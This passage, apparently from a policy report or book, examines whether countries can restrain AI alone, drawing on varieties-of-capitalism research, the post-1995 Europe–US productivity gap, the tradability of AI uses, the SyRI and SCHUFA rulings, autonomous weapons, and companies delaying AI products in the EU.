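The gap between the groups on collective agreements grew from 18 percentage points to 27, as the theory predicts. Legal protection against dismissal weakened in the coordinated countries but remained much stronger than in the liberal ones. Finance changed the most, with the gap in the size of stock markets falling from 19 points to 10. Hall and Gingerich's conclusion that the two systems did not converge much is therefore more convincing for labour than for finance.

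Average job tenure in the coordinated countries rose slightly, although the theory implies that the change in finance should have made long employment harder to sustain. Perhaps the effect takes longer than a decade to appear, or perhaps the institutions depend on each other less than Hall and Soskice believed. The size of a stock market is also an imperfect measure of how impatient investors are. Switzerland's is large, but Hall and Gingerich point out that its companies own many shares in one another, which protects them from takeovers.

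Averages can also hide changes within a single large country. Hall and Soskice had already noticed trouble in Germany's wage system, which international competition had weakened without any government repealing it. Large companies had reorganized their supply chains across borders, so a stoppage at one plant had become more expensive for them. They began to veto lockouts, in which employers close their plants to pressure a union. Without that threat, employers' associations could no longer hold down wages as effectively, and some smaller companies left the associations because they couldn't afford the wage agreements.

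Hall and Soskice expected countries like Germany to repair such breakdowns through negotiation, as Sweden had done when it replaced national wage bargaining with bargaining by sector. But the share of German employees covered by collective agreements kept falling, from roughly three-quarters in the late 1990s to about half by the early 2020s, according to surveys by the Institute for Employment Research, a German public research body.

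Even where an agreement still applies, it may bind an employer less than it used to. In 2004 the metalworkers' union and employers agreed at Pforzheim that individual companies could depart from the sector agreement to protect jobs or investment. A company that uses this exception to lengthen working hours still counts as covered, so coverage rates can understate how much has changed.

In *A Common Neoliberal Trajectory* (2011), Lucio Baccaro and Chris Howell argued that this has happened throughout western Europe. They examined 15 rich countries between 1974 and 2005 and concluded that all had moved towards giving employers more discretion. Some governments removed old institutions, while others kept them but changed what they did. For example, central bargaining was once a way to reduce inequality, but some countries later used it to hold down wages and make labour markets more flexible.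 A researcher who recorded only whether central bargaining existed would miss this change.

In *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity* (2014), Kathleen Thelen accepts that liberalization was widespread but distinguishes several forms of it. The United States mostly deregulated, weakening collective protection for nearly everyone. Germany kept strong protection for its industrial core while less secure jobs multiplied outside it. Denmark made employment flexible but supported and retrained people who lost their jobs. All three countries liberalized, but losing a job has very different consequences in each.

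Thelen's disagreement with Baccaro and Howell is partly about which differences matter. The countries have become more alike in how much discretion employers have, but they still differ greatly in who bears the risk when work changes. In *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism*, Hall and Thelen extended the original theory after critics complained that it neglected change. In their account, companies can stop following an institution or reinterpret it while its formal rules stay the same, so its survival depends on continuing political support.

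### Works councils and AI

German law on works councils shows how an old institution can apply to a new technology. Since 1972, an employer has needed the works council's agreement to introduce technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts interpret this to include systems that are merely capable of such monitoring. Much AI software records what its users do, so the rule often applies, although it was almost certainly not written with AI in mind. A 2021 reform made it easier for councils to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess AI.

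A 2024 case before the Hamburg labour court showed the limits of the rule. A company had allowed its employees to use ChatGPT through a web browser with private accounts, and its works council tried to stop this. The council's right of veto covered surveillance but not the use of AI as such, and the court found that the employer wasn't monitoring employees because it couldn't see how they used the accounts.

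At a German insurer, the works council could bargain over what claims software records about each adjuster. If automation eliminated many jobs, it could also negotiate compensation. But it generally couldn't stop the company from letting software decide claims. Only about two in five private-sector employees have a works council, and in workplaces without one, these rights have little practical effect.

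Coordination between employers and unions could be difficult to restore once lost. Hall and Soskice argue that it depends on each side knowing the other well enough to predict what it will do, which takes years. A coordinated economy can deregulate fairly easily, while a liberal one may pass the necessary laws and still fail to achieve coordination. Germany kept much of its system through decades of international competition, but a sector whose employers' association has dissolved may not be able to rebuild the association when workers want to negotiate over AI.

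## The Europe–United States productivity gap after 1995

A country that keeps its own institutions may still lose income as a result. The best evidence on how much comes from the spread of computers and the internet after 1995. These are general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use, and AI is probably another. American companies gained more from them than European companies did, and Europe's productivity began to fall behind after decades of catching up.

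Economists usually measure the productivity gap by labour productivity, or output per hour worked. According to an essay by Bart van Ark for BBVA OpenMind, the euro area's labour productivity rose from 85% of the American level in 1980 to more than 95% in 1995. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) cites estimates that American productivity growth then rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–1995 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, while European growth fell from 2.3% to 1.4%.

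The new gap of 0.8 percentage points a year adds up slowly. After ten years at these rates, Americans produce 24% more per hour and Europeans 15% more, so the United States has gained about 8% on Europe. At that pace, an economy would take 88 years to double in size relative to its rival. If slow adoption of AI reduces growth no more than slow adoption of computers did, a country that restrains AI will lose relative income long before it loses much of its international influence.

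### What growth accounting shows

Growth accounting divides the growth of output per hour among its sources. Suppose that capital per hour worked, which includes machines, buildings and software, grows by 3% a year, and that owners of capital receive a third of national income. Economists multiply these two figures to estimate that the extra capital adds one percentage point to the growth of output per hour. If output per hour grows by 2% and workers' skills stay the same, the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), or output from a given amount of labour and capital. TFP growth includes the effects of better organization and new ideas, but also errors in the statistics.

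Gordon and Sayed (2020), in *Transatlantic Technologies*, applied this method to the United States and ten western European countries, including Germany, France and Britain. For 1995–2005 they found these contributions to annual growth, in percentage points:

| | United States | Ten European countries |
|---|---|---|
| More computers, software and communications equipment per hour | 0.51 | 0.30 |
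| More of other kinds of capital per hour | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Better-qualified workers | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Growth in output per hour (rounded) | 2.17 | 1.26 |

Europe's slower accumulation of computers and software directly accounts for only 0.21 points of the 0.91-point gap, while TFP accounts for 0.50. But computers may have raised TFP too. If a supermarket chain buys a stock-control system and reorganizes its warehouses around it, the system counts as capital and most of the gain from reorganizing counts as TFP. Gordon and Sayed found that TFP also accelerated in the American industries that relied most on information technology (IT), which suggests that such reorganization was common.

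They then asked whether Europe had invested too little in IT or had got too little out of it. They estimated how strongly productivity growth in 27 industries responded to IT in Europe and in the United States, and their equations predicted American growth of 2.20% a year for 1995–2005. The prediction fell to 1.96% when they substituted Europe's IT investment, and to 1.78% when they instead substituted Europe's weaker response to IT. So Europe's weaker response seems to have mattered more than its lower investment. The estimates are rough, though, and industries that were already growing fast may have bought more computers, which would exaggerate the American response.

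### Which industries fell behind

Europe fell behind the United States in both using and making information technology. Bloom and colleagues cite *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer, 2008), which found the shortfall mainly in industries that used the technology heavily, such as retail, wholesale and finance. Gordon and Sayed also found a large shortfall in electrical machinery, the industry that makes computers. After 1995, annual productivity growth in that industry rose from 10.0% to 17.6% in the United States but fell from 5.5% to 4.8% in Europe.

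Gordon and Sayed's industry figures allow a rough estimate of how much each industry contributed to the gap. The last column is the difference in annual growth multiplied by the industry's average share of American market output, which excludes public services, education, health and real estate.

| Industry, 1995–2005 | US growth | European growth | Share of output | Contribution to the gap, in points |
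|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail | 4.3% | 1.8% | 19% | 0.5 |
| Electrical machinery, including computers | 17.6% | 4.8% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Professional and administrative services | 1.2% | −1.0% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Finance and insurance | 3.8% | 2.1% | 9% | 0.1 |
| Information and communications | 4.0% | 3.8% | 9% | 0.0 |

Together these come to about 1.3 points, the whole gap in the market economy, so differences in other industries roughly cancelled out. *The EU-US total factor productivity gap* (2008), a European Commission paper, similarly attributes most of the TFP gap to a few service industries and the manufacture of IT equipment, and finds that Europe did considerably better in network utilities. Europe's mix of industries contributed little to the gap in these years. Gordon and Sayed calculated that with the American mix, European productivity would have grown by 1.28% a year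 instead of 1.26%.

Investment in IT doesn't explain faster American productivity growth in every industry. Farms in both the United States and Europe invested little in IT, yet productivity in farming grew by 7.3% a year in the United States, compared with 3.5% in Europe.

After 2005, productivity growth slowed to 0.87% a year in the United States and 0.63% in Europe. The difference in growth rates had mostly disappeared, but Europe did not close the productivity gap that had already opened. Gordon and Sayed note that some economists had expected Europe to invest more in IT and have its own revival a few years later, but that this revival never came.

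This is a problem for the argument, based on Abiri's figures, that a country would lose little by pausing AI because the technology spreads fast. European companies could buy the same computers at similar prices all along. A country that lifted a restriction on AI after ten years might get the software within a day and still wait a long time for the productivity gains.

### American companies in Britain

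Europe's weaker payoff could come from its laws, markets and workforce, or from how its companies were run. Comparing countries can't easily separate these explanations, because American companies mostly operate under American conditions. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied American-owned workplaces in Britain, which faced the same laws and markets as other workplaces there.

Their data covered more than 11,000 British workplaces outside finance between 1995 and 2003. American multinationals owned about 8% of them, and other multinationals owned 31%. Other multinationals are a better comparison for the American ones than local firms are, since any company that operates abroad is likely to be better run than the average local firm.

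The American advantage was concentrated in the industries that used IT most. In those industries, a workplace with 10% more IT equipment and software produced about 0.5% more per employee if it was American-owned, but only about 0.1% more if it had a British or other non-American owner. These estimates account for other inputs and lasting differences between workplaces.

Bloom and colleagues used takeovers to test whether Americans had simply bought British businesses that were already good with computers. Before a takeover, workplaces that Americans later bought got no more out of their IT than workplaces bought by others. Two to three years afterwards, the American-bought workplaces got more out of their IT, while the other takeovers produced no such change. But the researchers had only 261 observations from before the takeovers, and the before-and-after difference is only weakly significant.

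Bloom and colleagues then combined data on 720 companies in seven European countries with a telephone survey of managers. Interviewers scored how each company hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people, without telling the managers about the scoring. American subsidiaries scored higher than those of other countries, and companies with high scores got more out of their computers. Once the analysis allowed for this, the American advantage was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant.

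The researchers used the American advantage in Britain to estimate the effect on whole economies. IT capital was growing by 22% a year, and American companies got an extra 0.037% of output from each 1% increase in IT capital, so their productivity in IT-intensive industries should have grown about 0.8 percentage points a year faster. Those industries employed about half the workforce, so the effect on the whole economy would be about 0.4 points, or half of the gap. This estimate may be too high because it assumes that the average company in the United States used IT as well as American multinationals' branches in Britain did.

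If about half of the gap came from practices that American companies could use under British law, then British law did not prevent companies from making the same gains as in the United States. But Britain's employment law was fairly lax by European standards, and the same practices might have been harder to use in France.

### Employment protection and risky technology

Bloom and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 across countries between the flexibility of employment law and their scores for managing people. The law evidently doesn't determine these scores by itself, because Germany has strong job protection and its companies still ranked second, behind those in the United States, among the twelve countries compared. Still, strict employment protection is the closest example of a democratic restraint in this history, since it limits how quickly an employer can replace people.

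In *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* (2016), Eric Bartelsman, Pieter Gautier and Joris de Wind explain how protecting workers from dismissal might affect a company's choice of technology. Suppose a company is considering a new system that has an even chance of earning €10 million or failing. If dismissing staff is cheap, the company loses €4 million when the system fails, so the system earns €3 million on average. If dismissing them is expensive, it loses €8 million, and the average drops to €1 million. A safe project that earns €2 million is therefore the better choice only when dismissals are expensive.

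Bartelsman and colleagues found that risky, innovative industries were smaller in countries with strict employment protection. Europe also had strict protection before 1995, when its productivity was still catching up with that of the United States. They argue that IT then made companies' results less predictable, which made the same laws more expensive for them. Their simulations attribute a considerable part of Europe's slowdown to this effect, though a simulation shows only that the effect could be that large.

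AI may be at least as unpredictable for the companies that adopt it. Job protection that a country has had for decades could then cost more than it used to, even if the country has passed no law about AI. The country could respond by weakening the protection or by reducing the cost of failed projects in other ways, such as supporting and retraining dismissed workers, as Denmark does.

### How large the gap is now

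Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) at the European Commission's request. According to Draghi, the EU's labour productivity fell from 95% of the American level in 1995 to below 80% in recent years, mainly because of the technology sector. He says that without that sector, EU productivity would have grown about as fast as American productivity over the past two decades.

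Draghi's comparison differs from the table above, in which shops and wholesalers contribute more than computer makers. This may be partly because it leaves out the late 1990s and includes many years after the American retail boom had ended. Europe's shortage of large companies that produce technology may now be a bigger problem than its poor use of technology.

The gap has also widened recently. The European Central Bank's *Economic Bulletin* (2024) found that output per hour rose by about 1% in the euro area and nearly 7% in the United States between late 2019 and mid-2024. Slow adoption of technology can't explain all of this difference, because Europe's energy prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

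Some popular figures make Europe's decline look worse than it was. Draghi's report says that the gap in total GDP grew from about 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023 at constant prices. But the American population grew faster, and price levels differ between Europe and the United States. After adjusting for both, the gap in income per person grew only from 31% to 34%. The report attributes about 70% of that gap to lower productivity. The rest reflects how much people work, and some Europeans prefer longer holidays to higher incomes.

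Hiring can also lower average productivity without making anyone less productive. If 90 people each produce €50 an hour and 10 less experienced people who each produce €30 join them, the average falls to €48, though total output rises. Bloom and colleagues accept that reforms that brought less skilled Europeans into work explain part of the slowdown after 1995.

Another objection is that the gap may reflect differences in how countries adjust for improvements in computers. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as powerful, statisticians may count it as two computers. Countries that make larger adjustments report faster growth. Bloom and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Mary O'Mahony and Bart van Ark that applied the same adjustments to Europe and the United States and still found a gap.

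Market size probably matters too. A retailer that spends €100 million on a logistics system pays €200,000 per shop if it has 500 shops, but €20,000 if it has 5,000. Europe's many languages and national rules make it harder to grow that large. But Bloom and colleagues found that a multinational's worldwide size did not explain how much its British branches got out of IT.

### What the gap implies for restraint of AI

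Some European countries restrained the shops that made the best use of computers, though Europe mostly did not choose to restrain computers themselves. France made it harder to open large stores in 1996, and Germany limited opening hours for decades. These laws protected small shopkeepers, town centres and shop workers' free evenings, and they may well have contributed to the productivity gap in retail. But no European parliament required a person to do what a computer could do, so the gap is not evidence of what such a law would cost.

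The gap gives a sense of how much a limit on AI could slow growth. Suppose the rule that humans must decide insurance claims slowed productivity growth across all of finance and insurance by 1.6 points a year, the amount by which European firms in that industry trailed American ones. The industry makes up 9% of market output, so the economy would grow about 0.15 points a year more slowly and be about 1.5% smaller after a decade than it would have been without the rule. Claims handling is only a small part of finance, so the real loss should be much smaller if AI's effects resemble those of earlier computers.

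AI could have much larger effects than those computers did. If it made countries that used it freely grow three percentage points a year faster than the rest, they would gain about a third relative to the rest within a decade. Voters who tolerate an 8% loss might not tolerate one that large. Restrictions across many industries would also cost more than a rule for one task, especially if compliance kept companies from reorganizing.

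The productivity gap is large and well known, and it has put pressure on European governments, but for more than two decades it did not stop Europe from regulating technology more strictly. In March 2000, EU leaders set out to make the Union the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy by 2010. They missed that target, and the EU still went on adding rules for technology companies. Its General Data Protection Regulation applied from 2018, and it passed major laws on online platforms in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024.

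Draghi criticized overlapping and inconsistent digital regulation in his report, which gave opponents of the EU's digital rules a stronger argument. The EU has since delayed part of the AI Act. Most of the digital rules came after the decade in which Europe fell behind fastest, so they cannot have caused that loss, but they could still make it harder for Europe to catch up. A government worried about slow growth can also change a digital rule much faster than it can change how companies are managed.

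## Which uses of AI face foreign competition and which do not

American retailers gained more from computers than European ones after 1995, but a supermarket in Ohio did not take customers from a supermarket in Lyon. French shoppers may have paid higher prices as a result, but French grocers could continue much as before. A machine-tool maker in Lyon, however, can lose orders to a German rival that automates faster.

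A use of AI is exposed to foreign competition if those who abstain from it can lose customers, investment or military security when other countries adopt it. It is sheltered if foreign adoption has little direct effect on those who abstain. The claim that one country cannot restrain AI alone is much stronger for exposed uses.

Three things suggest that a use of AI is exposed to foreign competition: its output crosses borders, like a translated contract but unlike a haircut; the customer or the firm can leave; or a rival's adoption makes the country less secure. A use is more likely to be sheltered if the adopter is a local monopoly, such as a court or a benefits office, which keeps its cases even if it handles them slowly. But a monopoly only protects against losing customers, so a national army with no competitor at home can still lose a war to a foreign one.

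The ratings below are judgments about typical cases.

| Use of AI | Output crosses borders | Customers or firms can leave | Rival's use reduces security | Local monopoly | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Exposed |
| Frontier model development | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Exposed |
| Software | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Exposed |
| Back-office services | Yes | Yes | No | No | Exposed |
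| Manufacturing | Yes | Slowly | Sometimes | No | Exposed |
| Lending | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mixed |
| Policing | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Mostly sheltered |
| Courts | No | Rarely | No | Yes | Sheltered |
| Welfare decisions | No | No | No | Yes | Sheltered |
| Schools | Rarely | Rarely | No | Mostly | Sheltered |
| Personal care | No | Rarely | No | No | Sheltered |

Frontier model development faces both commercial and security competition from abroad. A developer can sell access worldwide and build its next data centre in another country, and a rival government can use the resulting model for cyberattacks. Software companies face the same commercial pressure, and sometimes the same security problem. Manufacturers also compete through exports, though the carbon studies suggest that they are slow to relocate existing factories.

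Some uses of AI that are mostly sheltered from foreign competition still face a little of it. Companies can agree in a contract to take their disputes to a foreign court or arbitrator, though a couple seeking a divorce usually can't. Police forces don't compete with foreign forces for work, but foreign gangs can use AI to defraud people over the internet, which gives the police some reason to keep up. Universities compete for foreign students, though most children go to school near home.

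### What research on tradable work shows

Economists studied these questions in the 2000s, when people worried about American office jobs moving to India. In *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, Jensen and Kletzer (2010) reasoned that services that can be sold at a distance tend to cluster. Every town has child care, but insurance companies cluster in places like Hartford, Connecticut, and sell to the rest of the country. Using the 2000 census, they compared where each industry's workers were with where its customers were, and treated the industry as tradable if the mismatch was large enough.

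Their results support most of the table. Software publishing and scientific research were among the most concentrated services, while schools, nursing homes, child care, the justice system and the administration of social programmes were among the least concentrated. 96% of employment in legal jobs looked tradable, so a lawyer's research may face foreign competition even though a judge's decision does not.

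Clustering can mislead, however, because some highly concentrated jobs, such as those in the armed forces, are not going to move abroad. Jensen and Kletzer therefore built a second measure from the tasks in each job. Processing information and working with computers raised a job's score, while caring for people, dealing with the public and inspecting equipment lowered it.

The two measures give very different results for office and administrative support. The location measure put 93% of these workers in non-tradable jobs, because every town has offices with clerks, while the task measure put 64% in the most tradable group. The task measure is probably the better guide to AI, since it concerns work that could move rather than work that had already moved by 2000. When occupations are sorted into three classes, the two measures agree on only 41% of them, compared with about 33% expected by chance,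 though Jensen and Kletzer describe the overlap as considerable.

Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, surveyed 2,513 Americans in 2008 about their work. Some questions were about whether people could do their work from a remote location, and others were about face-to-face contact and how much quality would suffer without it. Trained coders also rated each job from the worker's description. All the methods suggested that around a quarter of American jobs could move abroad.

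That total is more reliable than the rating of any particular job. Workers and coders agreed that 8% of jobs were offshorable and disagreed about another 30%. Only 18% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

On an earlier index by Blinder, which runs from 0 to 100, data keypunchers scored 100, bookkeepers 84, factory workers about 68 and child care workers 0. *The tradability of services* (Gervais and Jensen, 2019) estimated trade costs for 969 industries and found that services were more expensive to trade on average, but that costs varied widely within each sector. An earlier version of the study found that counting tradable services nearly doubled the measured exposure of the American economy to foreign competition.

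All this research examined whether a person abroad could do the work, not whether a machine could. Blinder and Krueger found that routine jobs were no more offshorable than others. A self-driving taxi replaces a driver, but the ride still has to happen in the passenger's city, so a fleet in Shenzhen takes no fares from drivers in London.

Even so, probably more than a quarter of AI use is exposed to foreign competition. The tasks that made a job offshorable in Jensen and Kletzer's index, such as analysing data and recording information, are also tasks that AI does well. Adoption shows a similar pattern. In the U.S. Census Bureau's business survey in summer 2025, about one in four information companies reported using AI, roughly ten times the share among hotels and restaurants. Much of a country's AI use could therefore be exposed even if most of its jobs were sheltered.

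Lending is hard to rate because some parts of it can move abroad more easily than others. Jensen and Kletzer found that banks were distributed around the country in much the same way as their customers, but that credit authorizers and clerks ranked fifth among 457 service occupations for how easily their tasks could move abroad. They note that a bank keeps its customer relationships at home and moves its call centre abroad. Likewise, an AI system abroad could assess a loan that a local bank then makes. The same is largely true of insurance claims.

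### Two European rulings on automated decisions

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It could link 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing and property, and gave points for warning signs, such as having several lock-up garages and registering many vehicles in a short time. If someone's points reached a threshold, analysts checked the case and could send a risk report to the agencies involved.

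Civil-society groups, joined by a trade union confederation, sued the Dutch government over SyRI, a fraud detection system it had used only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods. The government refused to disclose the risk model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. As a result, neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system worked, or whether it treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law violated the right to respect for private life, and it declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding.

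The government's case concerned domestic fraud, which it estimated at €153 million in social security and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare. The court accepted that this was a serious problem. Dutch taxpayers would pay for any fraud that now went undetected, but no foreign government would gain from it, and a Belgian benefits office with a similar system could not have taken over Dutch cases.

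The ruling stopped SyRI, a secretive system, but it was fairly narrow. Officials, not SyRI, made the final decisions about benefits, and the court did not decide whether a risk report was itself an automated decision under EU data-protection law. It also left a broader law on data sharing in place and held that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. Political demand for such systems continued, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider law on data-sharing partnerships, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

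The second ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept secret how it weighted the factors, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. A German court asked the EU's highest court whether the score was itself a decision.

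In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that automated credit scoring is itself an automated decision, at least where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. EU law prohibits such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret the prohibition.

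If the rule had covered only the bank's final act, a lender could have avoided it by buying its decisions from another company, a risk the Court of Justice pointed to. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the rule by buying decisions from abroad, since a foreign company that scores EU residents for EU banks has no obvious advantage over SCHUFA. EU data-protection law also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so a lender abroad can't simply automate its refusals and compete for German borrowers.

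The ruling limited scoring but did not end it, and left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. It came from a court whose rulings bind 27 countries, so it is weaker evidence than SyRI about what one country can do alone. Neither case provides data on what happened to foreign competitors, so the argument that they gained little is based on who could serve the people affected.

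### Autonomous weapons

Suppose 30 attack drones arrive over the course of a minute, and a person needs ten seconds to approve each interception. She can approve six, so 24 get through. If the enemy had sent one drone, requiring her approval would have added almost no risk. An enemy can thus make a human-approval rule far more dangerous to keep by launching a coordinated swarm, whereas no foreign benefits office can make such a rule more dangerous for a Dutch one.

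Jamming creates a similar pressure. A drone that depends on a pilot is useless if the enemy cuts the radio link, so an army facing heavy jamming has reason to let software steer the last part of the flight. In a 2025 study of Ukraine for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Ukraine could hardly give up that advantage while Russia kept jamming.

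Letting a weapon steer itself towards a target that a person has chosen delegates less than letting it choose the target. A country could allow autonomous steering and forbid autonomous target selection, at least until jamming or the speed of combat made human selection impractical too. The American military's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not rule out either.

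Exposure to foreign competition therefore varies a good deal among military uses of AI. A ship defending itself against missiles may have seconds to respond, while officers often plan a strike on a building over hours or days. Requiring a person to approve the strike adds little delay, so a country could probably keep that rule even if its rivals did not. Delegating decisions to machines can also endanger a country's own forces and its allies. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

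### Indirect exposure

Foreign competition can also indirectly affect services that have no foreign rivals. If a country's exporters lose business to automated rivals, tax revenue falls and ministries may have to cut staff. If a benefits office with 1,000 caseworkers handling 200 files each loses a tenth of its caseworkers, the rest have about 222 files each, and software that decides the simple cases becomes more attractive. The government still has other choices, such as raising taxes or cutting other spending.

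Exporters also buy services that are not traded across borders, such as local bookkeeping, security and waste collection. Jensen and Kletzer allowed for this in their measure, because a non-tradable service may cluster around the industries that buy it. If such services make up 5% of an exporter's costs and a limit on AI makes them 10% more expensive, the exporter's total costs rise by 0.5%. A company with thin profit margins would notice this increase, but it would rarely be the main reason for losing a market. The increases would add up if limits applied to many services.

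Legislatures are most likely to miss AI that arrives in imported software. A school might buy a foreign learning platform to store homework and find that it also grades essays. A benefits office might buy case-management software that ranks applicants by default. Nobody in either place has decided to delegate these tasks, and the supplier may have little reason to build a different version for a small country. Large buyers can demand one in their contracts. The SCHUFA ruling suggests another remedy, which is to treat the software's score as a decision if officials nearly always follow it.

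Restraint could also weaken as the supply of skilled people shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and individuals will invest less in human skills once they expect AI to take over the work, even before it does. A country that requires human caseworkers might then struggle to find people willing to train for the job. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from replacing workers to use their growing wealth to influence governments. Both effects are plausible but speculative, and a government can counter the loss of skills by offering secure, well-paid jobs.

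### Why governments delegate without a foreign rival

Much government delegation has little to do with foreign competition. Ministries hope automation will save money, catch fraud and shorten queues, and would have reason to adopt it even without foreign rivals. The Dutch government, for example, defended SyRI as an efficient way to use its inspectors.

Australia began its Robodebt scheme in 2015 to save money on welfare. Software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year to estimate their earnings each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and received benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money. The government sent out hundreds of thousands of debt claims, many of them wrong, and conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It then had to repay people,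 so the scheme also failed to save money.

A local monopoly may be more willing to keep a bad system than a company with competitors. A bank that wrongly refuses good borrowers loses them to another bank, while a benefits office that wrongly refuses claimants saves money, at least until they appeal, because they have no rival office to go to. Claimants depend on courts, journalists and elections to correct the office's mistakes, and these can act without other countries' agreement.

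## What firms and users did when AI rules differed

Since 2023, firms and users have had several chances to avoid a rule on AI, because rules have differed between Europe and the United States and, for a month, between Italy and its neighbours. Their actions are better evidence than their stated intentions, and the two have sometimes differed greatly.

### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

OpenAI threatened to leave the EU on May 24, 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. Sam Altman said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Quartz). He also called the draft over-regulation and said he had heard that it would be pulled back. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, 2023).

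OpenAI then expanded in Europe. In September 2023 it announced its first EU office, in Dublin, with nine employees. Sifted linked the office to the AI Act, which Sifted expected to require companies with EU users to have a presence there. If that was the reason, the law attracted a few jobs rather than driving them away. OpenAI announced offices in Paris and Brussels in 2024 (The Next Web, 2024) and one in Munich in 2025.

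In July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* describes EU countries as among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. Leaving the EU would have meant losing those customers, which would have made financial sense only if the Act cost OpenAI more than they were worth.

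The threat may still have had some effect. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that documents showed the company working to weaken the draft while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. Legislators changed the draft before adopting it in 2024, but it is hard to say how much the threat contributed. OpenAI's decision to stay doesn't prove that it was bluffing, because it had said it would leave only if it couldn't comply.

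Other leading developers stayed too. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Google signed but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the major Chinese developers are not on the list. Signing shows only that a company intends to comply, and the Act applies to companies in the EU market whether or not they sign.

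OpenAI's record is a reason to be cautious about surveys of what companies might do. Abiri cites one by Tech Nation, a British technology network, in which 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the United Kingdom. Considering a move doesn't commit a founder to making one, and founders may want to leave for better access to investors as well as for laxer rules.

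### Products that arrived late or not at all

Companies have withheld individual products from Europe much more often than they have left it. These are some of the best-known cases, with the reasons the companies gave:

| Product | Stated reason | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant, 2024 | The Irish privacy regulator objected to training on users' posts | Arrived in March 2025 with fewer features |
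| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | The Digital Markets Act | Reached iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the United States |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images, 2024 | Unpredictable regulation | The licence excluded individuals and companies based in the EU |
| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | The Digital Markets Act | No date for iPhones and iPads when Apple announced it in June 2026 |

Fortune (2025) reported that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was still unavailable in the EU and the United Kingdom that January. OpenAI released it there at the end of February, less than three months after its initial launch.

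A list like this shows that companies hold products back, but measuring how often requires counting the products that arrived on time as well. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* did so for 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11% came late to the EU or never came, compared with 7% for the United Kingdom. The delay could be fairly short. The web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for example, reached the EU 71 days late.

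Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, according to Euronews (2026). In nine others, GovAI found mainly non-regulatory causes, such as too little computing power or missing language support. Most of the regulatory delays came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026). GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months the data covered, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after that period.

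The EU's figure is higher than the United Kingdom's, even though Britain kept a close copy of the GDPR when it left the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applies to language models. So the delays probably depend on how regulators act as well as on what the law requires, and a government could shorten some of them without weakening any protection.

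A company may also exaggerate the law's role in its decisions. Bill Echikson, a technology-policy researcher quoted by Fortune, blames most delays on uncertainty about fines but thinks some companies may be making a political point about overregulation. Apple's dispute with the European Commission shows how hard it is to determine a company's motive. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires Apple to let rival products work with its devices. Apple said that regulators' reading of the act would give any virtual assistant access to users' private data without adequate protection, and that the Commission had accepted none of its proposals. The Commission replied that Apple had simply asked for an exemption and that withholding the product was "Apple's and Apple's only" decision. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* puts the requested exemption at 18 months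 or more.

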